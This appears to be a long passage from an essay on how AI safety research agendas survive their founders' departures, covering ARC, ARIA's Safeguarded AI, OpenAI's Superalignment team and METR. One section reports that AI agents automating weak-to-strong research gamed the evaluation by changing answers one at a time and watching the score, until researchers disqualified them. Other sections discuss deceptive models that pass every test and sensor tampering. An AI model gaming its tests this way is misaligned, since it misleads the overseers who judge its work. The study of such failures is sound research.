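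The library may not have caused this. Capable researchers tend to use good tools, and these six might have become influential without it. Some also had ties to Nanda. He co-authored Chughtai's paper in the gallery, and by 2025 Conmy worked at Google DeepMind, as Nanda does. Lee Sharkey, who led the 2025 paper, had commented on Nanda's list. They may have learned how to choose problems by talking to Nanda and to one another. If so, the list and the library played a smaller part, by bringing them together.

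They also chose their own direction. The 2025 paper gives much more space to uses such as monitoring than a list of puzzles for beginners could. This is good for the field, but it would disappoint an originator who wanted people to keep asking one particular question. Nanda's own agenda of reverse-engineering networks is rated "untested" because he still leads a team in the field and changed its direction himself.

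The objection is therefore mostly right about what these materials contain, but they help a succession plan mainly by producing candidates. A team could look for those candidates by asking everyone who finishes a published problem to propose the next one and defend it. If a student shows that the dip at step 12,000 came from Lind's planted errors, and then asks whether the first appearance of hiding at step 9,000 did too, Lind's team should offer that student a job.

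## Preparing a deputy to take over

A student who solves one of Lind's problems and proposes a good second one would be a promising hire, but Lind couldn't hand her team to that student next month. Choosing one follow-up experiment is much easier than choosing what four people should do for two years. People learn to make that larger choice mainly by working beside someone who already can, so a team has to start preparing a deputy before the originator plans to leave.

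### Research deputies and operations deputies

Many teams have a second-in-command who handles hiring, budgets and contracts. This operations deputy can keep everyone paid after the originator leaves, and a team without one may collapse even if its research is going well. But only a research deputy can take over choosing projects. A board in a hurry may confuse the two roles, because funders often know the operations deputy better.

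To find out whether a deputy has practised leading the research, a board could ask them for the last three research decisions they made without consulting the originator, and for one case in which the originator disagreed and the deputy's choice stood. A deputy who can't name any may be an excellent manager or scientist, but has not yet had that practice.

### How to hand over

The originator should choose someone who already makes research decisions, even if another member of the team has written better papers. The team's fastest programmer might still bring the originator every odd result to interpret, whereas a colleague who decides that an odd result is an artefact and explains why is already doing part of the originator's job.

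Next, the originator hands over one kind of decision at a time, starting with the easiest to reverse. Lind's deputy might spend two months choosing which errors to plant in the coding tasks, then three months choosing which experiments to run. After that, the deputy decides which surprising results to pursue and, finally, whether to give up the search for a pattern inside the network. Each time, Lind writes down her choice but doesn't share it until the deputy has decided. They then compare reasons, and the deputy's choice stands unless it would do lasting damage.

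An hour of this a week for 40 weeks would take each of them about one working week. Most of the benefit comes from disagreements, because they make Lind explain judgments that she would otherwise make without noticing. If the two never disagree, the deputy may have learned to predict Lind's answers instead of judging the problem, which will stop working when the research reaches a question Lind never faced.

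The deputy should also explain the agenda in public. People outside the team ask about things that colleagues take for granted, and they soon start bringing their questions to the deputy instead of the originator. The deputy should lead at least one grant application while the originator is still there. A funder who first meets the deputy after the originator resigns has to judge a new leader and a shaken team at the same time.

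The originator and the board then set a date for the handover. Without one, the originator can always find a reason to wait for the next result, and a deputy who has waited three years may take a job elsewhere. The originator and the board should also agree in writing on the very few decisions the originator can still make after that date.

### The Alignment Research Center without Christiano

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 and left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. ARC Evals had already become METR, which left ARC as a small group of theorists working on Christiano's agenda. Jacob Hilton then took over as ARC's leader.

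ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its inner workings, because tests may miss the one situation in which a model would do something catastrophic. It hopes to write these explanations in a mathematical language that computers can use, though they would probably be far too large for a person to read. A computer could then use them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and developers could train the model to make one less likely, even if nobody had ever seen one happen.

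Hilton explained this agenda publicly the same year in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), which places ARC's main publications on a single diagram and describes two uses for the explanations. These are low probability estimation, which means calculating the chance of a rare output, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model gets a good result for an unusual reason, such as tampering with a sensor. Hilton reported that, on small language models, a method inspired by the agenda had so far beaten random testing at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but not a deliberate search for inputs that produce them. Hilton later presented the work to other researchers in a talk, *Low probability estimation*.

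Hilton also listed unsolved problems, two of which became important later. Capacity allocation is the problem of deciding which parts of a model's behaviour to explain, since explaining everything seemed too hard. The problem of empirical regularities is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and analysing the network won't reveal why those events happened.

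Another attempt to explain the agenda was repeatedly delayed. David Matolcsi joined ARC in October 2023, noticed that the team had never written down many of its main questions, and volunteered to do so. Matolcsi wanted an account that would sound right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood the agenda most fully, but never felt able to write one and kept putting it off. The posts appeared only after Matolcsi left in January 2025. Matolcsi thinks this delay is a big part of why ARC had published so little about its plans.

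Nine months after Christiano left, at least one of his former staff was still judging explanations of the agenda by whether he would recognise them. A rough draft for Christiano to correct would have helped more, and might have shown whether he and Xu agreed.

Matolcsi had also stopped believing in the agenda. Colleagues usually gave the ambitious version a 10–20% chance of success, but Matolcsi put it at about zero, largely because nobody knew how to solve capacity allocation or deal with empirical regularities. ARC introduced these critical posts on its own blog.

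### Outperforming sampling

In 2025 ARC chose a more specific goal, which Eric Neyman and colleagues explained in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. The team aimed to get better estimates from the same amount of computing by understanding the network's structure.

Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one random input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

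10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this by simply running the model would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results, using only about 3 million inputs in total.

The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC therefore needs a reliable way to discover such properties of a network and to notice when they don't hold.

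The team turned its goal into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Averaging the results of N random runs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single run. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method can do at least as well in about the same computing time by reasoning from the network's structure. The method may use an explanation of the network, provided it is not much larger than the network. Neyman and colleagues expect that a method that always matches sampling would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure to exploit.

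The method must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not fully defined. Mike Winer, another ARC researcher, describes the main rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, one may not conclude that a model does well on average because it did well on 100 random inputs. This matters because a deceptive model might behave well on every input anyone tests.

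ARC's first detailed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network without running it. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how the first layer changes the distribution's average, spread and finer features of shape. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the output.

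On networks 256 units wide, Wu and colleagues' best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also tested rare events, using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs. The typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which so few runs would almost certainly miss.

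However, these networks had random weights, and the method has no good guarantee for trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. The result is therefore far from a method for aligning AI.

The new goal probably made ARC easier to lead without Christiano. ARC previously had no particular benchmark for judging whether a method was good enough. Now any competent researcher can judge progress by comparing an estimate with the results of sampling, without asking Christiano.

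It also gave outsiders more to do. Winer thinks ARC can easily divide up the search for new estimation methods and give academics the kinds of problems they know best. In 2026 ARC announced a public contest to improve on its methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, had already suggested a test case for one of ARC's other conjectures.

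Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is working out what goal to train a model towards, because it needs people who understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment field, and there are few of them. Soares's distinction between divisible and serial work therefore seems to apply within ARC's agenda as well as between agendas.

### How far the agenda changed

Winer wrote that much of what ARC now considers central appears in neither Hilton's post nor Matolcsi's. Estimation methods come first, followed by ways to find structure in a network as training creates it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, one of the two main uses Hilton described, is "mostly on the back burner". Winer could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

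The plan for dealing with Matolcsi's objections has changed too. In a reply after returning to ARC, Christiano said the team had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier. ARC used to think it might have to accept some facts about a computation, such as how many pawns a queen is worth in chess, without explaining them. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. A single explanation would cover all of a model's learned structure, so the team would not have to decide which behaviours deserved explaining. Facts about the outside world would still have to come from data, and ARC has done much less work on that part.

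These changes make the agenda more ambitious but also easier to test. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into a better estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC is still working on Christiano's central question of how to explain a network well enough to predict behaviour that nobody has seen.

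### How much did Christiano do while he was away?

The team seems to have chosen its new direction largely without Christiano, but it used a method he had helped to invent. Wu and colleagues credit the sampling conjecture to Neyman and five colleagues, who do not include Christiano. In the same 2025 post, the team said it already had an algorithm for random networks, experiments showing that the algorithm could compete with sampling, and a sketch of the proof. But the algorithm builds on cumulant propagation, a technique that Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022.

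Christiano also stayed in touch. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 mentioned that Christiano still seemed to think the team could resolve the objections. By May 2026 he was also contributing to the research. Wu and colleagues name him and Hilton as joint senior authors of their paper, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes it as joint work with him. It is unclear when he went from occasional adviser to full collaborator, and therefore exactly how much of that paper the team could have produced without him.

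Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton became vice-president of research. ARC's staff page also lists Christiano as president and as one of three board members. It lists five full-time researchers but does not list Xu, who along with Christiano once had the fullest view of the agenda, or Neyman, who led the work on the sampling conjecture. If both have left, ARC has lost two of the people best able to replace its founder.

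The verdict for ARC is "untested". Hilton's team passed much of the test, because it chose a new problem, explained why and made progress on it in 2025. But the two years after Christiano's departure ended only in April 2026, the main paper since then is partly his work, and he now directs the research again.

Christiano may not stay full-time for long. When he returned, he said that ARC's research would be his main focus for the next six months, but that he might later spend more time advising governments and AI companies. He was also advising the US government one day a week, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. ARC has been looking for a chief of staff, who should take on some of his management work. If he left again, though, ARC would need Hilton or someone else to keep making research decisions.

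### Safeguarded AI and fixed terms

The managers of ARIA, the British research funder, describe its programmes as "designed to outlive their founders". Programme directors usually serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The managers think that a deadline makes directors bolder and quicker to cut projects that aren't working, and that changing directors regularly brings in new ideas.

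David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", originated ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed that people should use powerful AI through a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI act only after a proof that it met agreed safety limits. This would work in four steps:

1. People and AI systems build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI will act.
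2. They write down a safety limit. For example, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the first one stays within the limit.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof before anyone puts the AI to work.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model of the world behind it, so the programme also had to give experts good ways to build and check such models. Dalrymple planned three strands: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. More broadly, Dalrymple hoped that rival countries and companies would agree to rely on gatekeepers, and thought this might happen if the approach could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the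 meantime.

Dalrymple cancelled most of the machine-learning strand before handing over the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded expectations and that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably soon exist anyway. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that the programme would more likely than not fund none of the applicants. The technology officer asked whether they could stop the process immediately, which had not occurred to Dalrymple, and the chief executive soon agreed.

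Ammann took over as director in early 2026, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, she had helped to run the programme since before it began, and had "effectively been running" it alongside Dalrymple. Other staff handled operations and logistics, so she was a research deputy. ARIA did not change the contracts, funding or objectives of the teams building the tools. It has since appointed Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification and machine learning, as science and technology lead, Ammann's former title. If he also takes part in research decisions, ARIA has already begun to prepare its next deputy.

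Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, published a new programme thesis in May 2026. It differs from Dalrymple's in four main ways.

| | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that a gatekeeper can make powerful AI safe to use | Help AI agents produce software, designs and models that come with proofs |
| Wider route to safety | International agreement to use advanced AI only through gatekeepers | A society that is better able to withstand attacks and failures |
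| Machine learning | One of three strands | No separate strand; its £18 million goes to the tools |
| First applications | Areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |

The two theses share much of their mathematics. Both directors want a common language that can combine different kinds of scientific model, including models of systems that change continuously or at random. Both also want to limit the harm an AI might do compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. A researcher working on this theory could have moved from one thesis to the other with little disruption.

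The purpose has changed more. Dalrymple wanted to control what powerful AI systems do, while Ammann puts more emphasis on checking what they make. If an AI writes a program for a water system, for example, a proof could show that certain attacks on the program will fail. This would be useful even if no government required a gatekeeper, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous AI from acting outside the systems that people had verified. Ammann's stated reason for the change is that timely international agreement has become less likely.

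It is hard to tell how much of this was Ammann's own choice. She took part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple was already considering a formally verified firewall as the next demonstration, which suggests he was moving towards the cybersecurity work she now leads. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had run an earlier American programme on verified software, which Ammann cites as evidence that the approach can work. Dalrymple, Ammann and Fisher may all have preferred this direction for the same good reasons. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight new cybersecurity projects, and Ammann's independence will be easier to judge from her later decisions, such as which of them she extends and which she stops.

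The verdict is "untested", because the handover happened less than two years ago. If Ammann's version keeps producing results, the verdict will probably be "changed" rather than "continued". But the programme is due to end in December 2027, a few months before the two-year mark. To pass the test, the work will need new funding or a new host, and Ammann lists long-term maintenance of the tools as an open question.

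### Would fixed terms work for other teams?

A fixed term makes the originator's departure predictable, so the organisation can appoint a deputy early and tell everyone when the change will come. Nobody then has to see the handover as a loss of confidence. The fixed term also sets a date for the outside review that should come with any change of leader.

ARIA has an unusual advantage in replacing a leader, though, because its director chooses and guides projects while outside teams do most of the research under contract. When Dalrymple stepped down, those teams kept their own leaders and most of their work. At ARC, the leader may also help invent the mathematics, in which case replacing the leader takes away part of the research.

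Three years is also very short for theory. A director who has to show progress before leaving may prefer work that produces quick demonstrations. Dalrymple and Ammann had good reasons to move towards cybersecurity, but results also come faster in that field. We can't tell from Safeguarded AI whether a fixed term would suit a problem that needs ten years of work. A small theory group might do better with a five-year term and a named deputy from the third year, as long as the originator could stay on as an ordinary researcher.

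### The former leader as adviser

Dalrymple's new role is similar to those of Clifton, who became a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Irving, who stayed on as an adviser to AISI. An adviser can supply knowledge that nobody thought to write down. The laser builders got such knowledge by telephoning a laboratory that had a working laser. If Ammann finds an odd restriction in the design of a tool, Dalrymple may be able to explain it in five minutes. Without that explanation, her team might spend a month removing something it needs.

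But an adviser can remain the real leader. Staff who dislike a decision may take it to the person who used to decide, and funders may wait for that person's approval. This can happen even if the adviser doesn't interfere. At ARC, Matolcsi delayed publication because of what Christiano and Xu might think, though nothing in Matolcsi's account suggests that either of them had asked for a delay.

The handover is incomplete if the new leader can't make an important decision that the adviser opposes. A board can check this by asking for an example of such a decision after the first year. If there have been no disagreements, it could ask the staff whom they would go to to get a project stopped. ARIA has named Ammann as director and has not publicly given Dalrymple any power to overrule her. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show how the arrangement works in practice.

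A few limits make the adviser's role safer. The adviser answers questions when the new leader asks, but doesn't hear appeals from staff or attend the meetings where the team chooses its projects. The appointment ends after a year unless the new leader asks to renew it. The adviser can still criticise the work in public, as any other researcher could, because the new leader needs to hear about mistakes.

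ARC's situation is harder, because its originator has come back with full authority. Christiano could now complete the preparation that his first departure cut short. He could let Hilton choose all of ARC's projects for the next year, write down his own choices separately, and overrule Hilton only if a mistake would be very damaging. If Christiano then returned to government, ARC would know how well Hilton's choices had worked out, and Hilton would know where the two of them disagreed.

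## Sharing the lead between two people

If one of two co-leads leaves, the other is already making decisions, whereas a deputy can take over only when the originator gives up control. How much co-leadership protects the research depends on what the two people share.

In some pairs, both people direct research. Each chooses projects, interprets odd results and can say when to drop an idea, so if one leaves, the other can replace their scientific judgment. In other pairs, one person directs the research and the other runs the organisation, which is roughly how Beth Barnes and Emma Abele divided the work at METR. If the research lead leaves such a pair, the other is no better prepared to take over the science than an operations deputy would be.

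Even two scientists may not be able to do this. Suppose Lind shares the lead with a colleague, Osei. Lind studies when hiding begins, Osei looks for the pattern inside the network, and after two years neither could run the other's half. They could check for this problem by swapping halves for a month. Each would choose the next experiment in the other's half, and the person who usually runs that half would say whether the choice was sensible.

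### How much safer are two leads than one?

Suppose each lead has a constant 25% chance of leaving each year, and nobody replaces a lead who leaves. A single lead stays for two years with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the chance of losing that lead within two years is about 44%. If two leads leave independently of each other, the chance of losing both within those two years is 0.4375 × 0.4375, or about 19%.

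Co-leads are rarely independent, because they usually have the same employer and the same funder. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year of a shared shock, such as a boardroom fight or a cancelled grant, that removes both. Each lead's total chance of leaving is still 25% a year. To stay for a year, a lead must escape the shock and also have no personal reason to go. If *q* is the yearly chance of leaving for a personal reason,

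0.85 × (1 − *q*) = 0.75, so *q* ≈ 11.8%

The chance of losing both leads within two years then follows in three steps:

1. A shock happens at some point in the two years with probability 1 − 0.85² ≈ 27.8%.
2. If no shock happens, each lead leaves for personal reasons with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² ≈ 22.1%, and both do so with probability 0.221² ≈ 4.9%.
3. The total is 0.278 + 0.722 × 0.049, or about 31%.

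Each person is as likely to leave as before, but the team's risk of losing both has risen from 19% to 31%. Shared shocks account for almost nine-tenths of the 31% risk.

The rates are invented, and a team that quickly replaced the first leader to leave would do better than these figures. But the model also leaves out the chance that one departure causes the other. In companies, other senior managers are much more likely to leave around the time the chief executive does.

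### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team together. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over those four years.

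Both leads were accomplished researchers, so either could probably have judged the science alone. Their influence inside the company was much less equal. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said that only Sutskever had enough influence to get the team computing power.

The team lost that influence after four months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. He remained an employee and, on paper, the team's co-lead for about another half a year. Some reports said he was co-leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no role in directing it after November, which left the team with one working lead.

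The same sources said the team never received anything close to 20%, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the problem got worse after the board fight. Another said it had existed from the beginning, so Sutskever's absence may explain only part of it. The promise was also too vague to enforce. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and a large amount in the fourth.

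Leike announced his resignation on 14 May 2024, immediately after Sutskever announced his, as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike wrote that week that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ten months into the planned four-year project, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company.

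These departures look much more like the result of one conflict than two independent decisions, although the conflict took six months to remove both people. It removed Sutskever first, and losing him probably made Leike's job harder. Leike could still provide scientific judgment during those months, but he could not replace Sutskever's standing with management.

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another researcher on the team, went to Anthropic, and John Schulman followed in August. Sutskever cofounded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI had already let Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov go, and had moved Izmailov off the team before that, according to NE Herald.

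### Weak-to-strong generalisation

One of the team's research lines is easy to follow after the break-up. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a much stronger model. People may one day have to supervise AI that writes a million lines of code they can't understand. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman AI:

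1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could possibly do.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

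If the small teacher gets 60% of answers right, the large student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the copy, or 0.5. A student that reproduced all its teacher's mistakes would recover nothing. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, its original training on text, so the teacher may only need to show it which task to do.

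On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train their models.

The test may also be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had been trained on plenty of human-level work before a small, weak model supervised it, but nobody has written superhuman work to train a future model on. A future model that can predict people very well may also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could imitate the small model's.

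The experiment was nevertheless easy for outsiders to continue. Its ten primary authors did not include Leike or Sutskever, they released the code, and the method works with any pair of weaker and stronger models. Outsiders could also measure progress on their own because the score is a single number.

Other groups soon began to work out why the method succeeds. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits OpenAI with the idea and then lists theoretical papers led by Charikar, Mulgund and Yao, none of whom co-wrote the original. Their main result resembles Pythagoras' theorem. Under certain assumptions,

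student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

After training, the student's average squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the average squared difference between the two. If the teacher's error is 10 and the difference is 3, the student's error is at most 7. The proofs assume that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Real neural networks don't necessarily satisfy this assumption.

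*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extended the result to another measure of error. It also showed that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

Researchers were still choosing new questions in 2026. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports tests on hundreds of saved versions of language models, in which weak-to-strong generalization emerged in a distinct transition during pre-training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how a student can learn the teacher's task while keeping knowledge that the teacher never had. Both results support the original guess that the teacher draws out what the student already knows.

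Some of the newer work uses the technique for a different purpose. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model's most confident labels helped train models 14 and 28 times its size. On questions from four online forums, a judging model preferred the trained models' answers to a baseline's 56.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for models trained on human labels. Cheap labels are useful whether or not anyone builds superhuman AI, so this work is weaker evidence that researchers are still pursuing the original question.

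### The line at Anthropic

Leike and Kirchner returned to the question with three colleagues at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). The team gave the question to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat answers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared their findings and code.

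In the transfer tests reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems and 47% on coding. The second best recovered 75% on maths but made coding worse. The researchers found no significant improvement when they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but a successor who relied on agents to continue the research would need to know enough to do the same.

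The study combined two parts of the Superalignment plan, since automated researchers were now working on how to supervise stronger models. Kirchner has since taken the automation further. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, and set aside problems that are hard for people to supervise. Their work therefore continues the plan for an automated researcher more than it continues the study of weak supervisors.

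Weak-to-strong generalisation counts as "moved with the originator", because OpenAI disbanded the team and almost two years later Leike's new colleagues were producing results on the same central question. It is a stronger case than debate because the other groups seem able to choose and solve problems without him. If Leike and Kirchner gave it up, it would have a good chance of becoming "continued". Having two leads contributed little to this, and the public code, cheap experiments and clear score probably contributed more.

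### Co-chief executives

Krause, Priem and Love (2015), in *Who's in charge here?*, studied 71 pairs of co-chief executives at American public companies to see whether companies did better when the two really shared power. Companies performed better when one of the pair was more powerful, although the advantage shrank and then reversed when the gap became very large. According to Hübner and Gausling, in *A Reconsideration of Corporate Monarchy*, the data covered 2000 to 2010, and the study measured power by combining salary, years in post, share ownership and whether either person chaired the board.

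One explanation is that someone has to make the final decision. But success could widen the gap between the two leaders, for example if a board rewards whichever executive it credits with a good year.

Arena, Ferris and Unlu (2011), in *It Takes Two*, were more favourable to shared leadership. Share prices tended to rise when companies appointed co-chief executives, and these companies had higher valuations than similar ones with a single chief. The pairs usually had complementary education or duties. Hübner and Gausling, who favour the arrangement, report that the partnerships in the study's 111 firms lasted about 4.5 years on average, about as long as a single chief executive's tenure. Fortune (2020) found that partnerships in the 1,000 largest American companies lasted a median of only 2.1 years, against 4.9 for chief executives of the top 500. The two partnership figures may differ because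 the samples do, and because a few very long partnerships can raise an average without changing the median.

This evidence bears only weakly on research teams. Companies choose when to appoint two chiefs, often after a merger, so even careful comparisons may miss other ways those companies differ. Share prices are a poor measure of whether anyone can choose the next experiment. Most importantly, these studies did not test whether having two leaders helped a company cope with losing one. Complementary skills seem to help companies, but they could make a scientist harder to replace.

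Studies of scientific papers are more relevant, though they measure citations rather than survival. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Shared Leadership in Scientific Teams* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 1.8 million computer science papers with two experienced leaders. Pairs in which one leader had published for 10 to 15 years and the other for more than 20 ranked 1–2% higher in citations than pairs with careers of similar length.

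*Do more heads imply better performance?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined who conceived the experiments in more than 140,000 papers, most of them biomedical. As more of a team's members helped conceive the experiments, citations first rose and then fell. The papers also became less disruptive, meaning that later researchers more often cited them alongside older work rather than in place of it. Two leads who must agree on everything may therefore settle on safer projects than either would choose alone.

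### Setting up a pair

Given this arithmetic, it seems better to separate the leads before adding more. Different employers are best, but different funders or sites also remove some shared risks. A co-lead at a university usually can't see an AI company's unreleased models, which can be a serious drawback. Weak-to-strong generalisation suits such a pair well, since Wen and colleagues did their main experiments on small models that anyone can download.

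A third person should be ready to direct the research. If that person works in the same place and faces the same shocks, the chance of losing everyone within two years falls only from 31% to 29%. If they work elsewhere and have an independent 25% chance of leaving each year, the chance of losing everyone falls to about 14%. A former team member at another organisation could fill this role by reviewing the project list every few months.

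The leads also need a written way to settle disagreements. Feigen, Jenkins and Warendh (2022), in *Is It Time to Consider Co-CEOs?*, advise pairs to agree on one at the start, along with terms on which either can leave. They suggest that a board hear a dispute only if both people bring it. These recommendations come from consultants who studied ten companies, not from an experiment, but they take little effort to follow.

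Lind and Osei could each have the final word on half the projects and swap halves every year. Each project would have one decision-maker, and both leads would keep getting practice at making decisions. If Osei wanted to abandon coding tasks and Lind didn't, each would write a page of reasons, then they would look for a two-week experiment that could change either's mind. If they found none, the third person would decide, because the choice affects the whole agenda. A successor could read those pages to see where two informed people had disagreed.

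Any promise of resources should be equally specific, so that it doesn't depend on the more influential lead staying. For Superalignment, OpenAI could have promised a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter and named the executive who had to approve any cut. Leike would then have known by the end of 2023 exactly how far behind the company was on its promise.

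## Moving a team into its own organisation: ARC Evals and METR

OpenAI could disband the Superalignment team because it employed the researchers and controlled their budget and chips. A spin-out takes that power away from the host organisation, but the team then has to raise its own money, run its own payroll and protect its own secrets. It also depends on its originator as much as before.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. It began inside ARC, which Christiano was running when it hired Beth Barnes in 2022. Her project there became ARC Evals. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December it became METR. A team leaving a university, as GovAI left Oxford, goes through much the same steps.

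### Running the team separately inside the host

A team that may leave should first take charge of its own budget, hiring and research decisions while the host still handles payroll and legal work. If the team handles any of these badly, it finds out while mistakes still do little harm.

ARC Evals did at least part of this. Barnes ran the project with a small group of employees and contractors, and described it as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work. Christiano advised it, as did Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The December announcement called the time at ARC an "incubation period", so by then the team was presenting the arrangement as temporary.

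The usual danger is that the team is separate in name but still depends on its host. Suppose Lind's team shares an engineer with the rest of its host, and the host's director quietly settles the team's arguments. When the team leaves, it loses the engineer and has no practice at settling arguments by itself. Lind could check for this by listing every decision from the past three months that someone outside the team made or reversed.

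A spin-out also needs someone to set up the new organisation. Emma Abele joined as chief of staff in March 2023, six months before the announcement, and METR's *Emma Abele* profile credits her with helping to form the independent nonprofit. Without someone in that job, an originator can easily spend a year on leases and employment law, leaving nobody to direct the research when funders are watching it most closely.

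### Deciding that the missions differ

A team has a good reason to leave its parent organisation when the two need different things. A disagreement about money or personalities is a poor reason, because it may pass while the burdens of independence remain. One way to check whether their needs differ is to ask each group which three people it would hire next if it had the money. If the lists don't overlap, the groups are already separate organisations in most important respects.

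ARC and ARC Evals would probably have passed that test easily. ARC's theorists needed mathematicians and time, and had little need for contact with AI companies, while ARC Evals needed engineers and mostly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ARC Evals was also considering whether to write safety standards and certify companies that met them. To do that it would have to look impartial, which matters far less in theoretical research.

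The team was also moving into policy. A week after announcing the spin-out, it published an explanation of responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. By February 2025, METR listed such policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If ARC had kept the team, Christiano's theory group would have become a small part of an organisation best known for evaluations and policy.

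### Creating the legal body and its board

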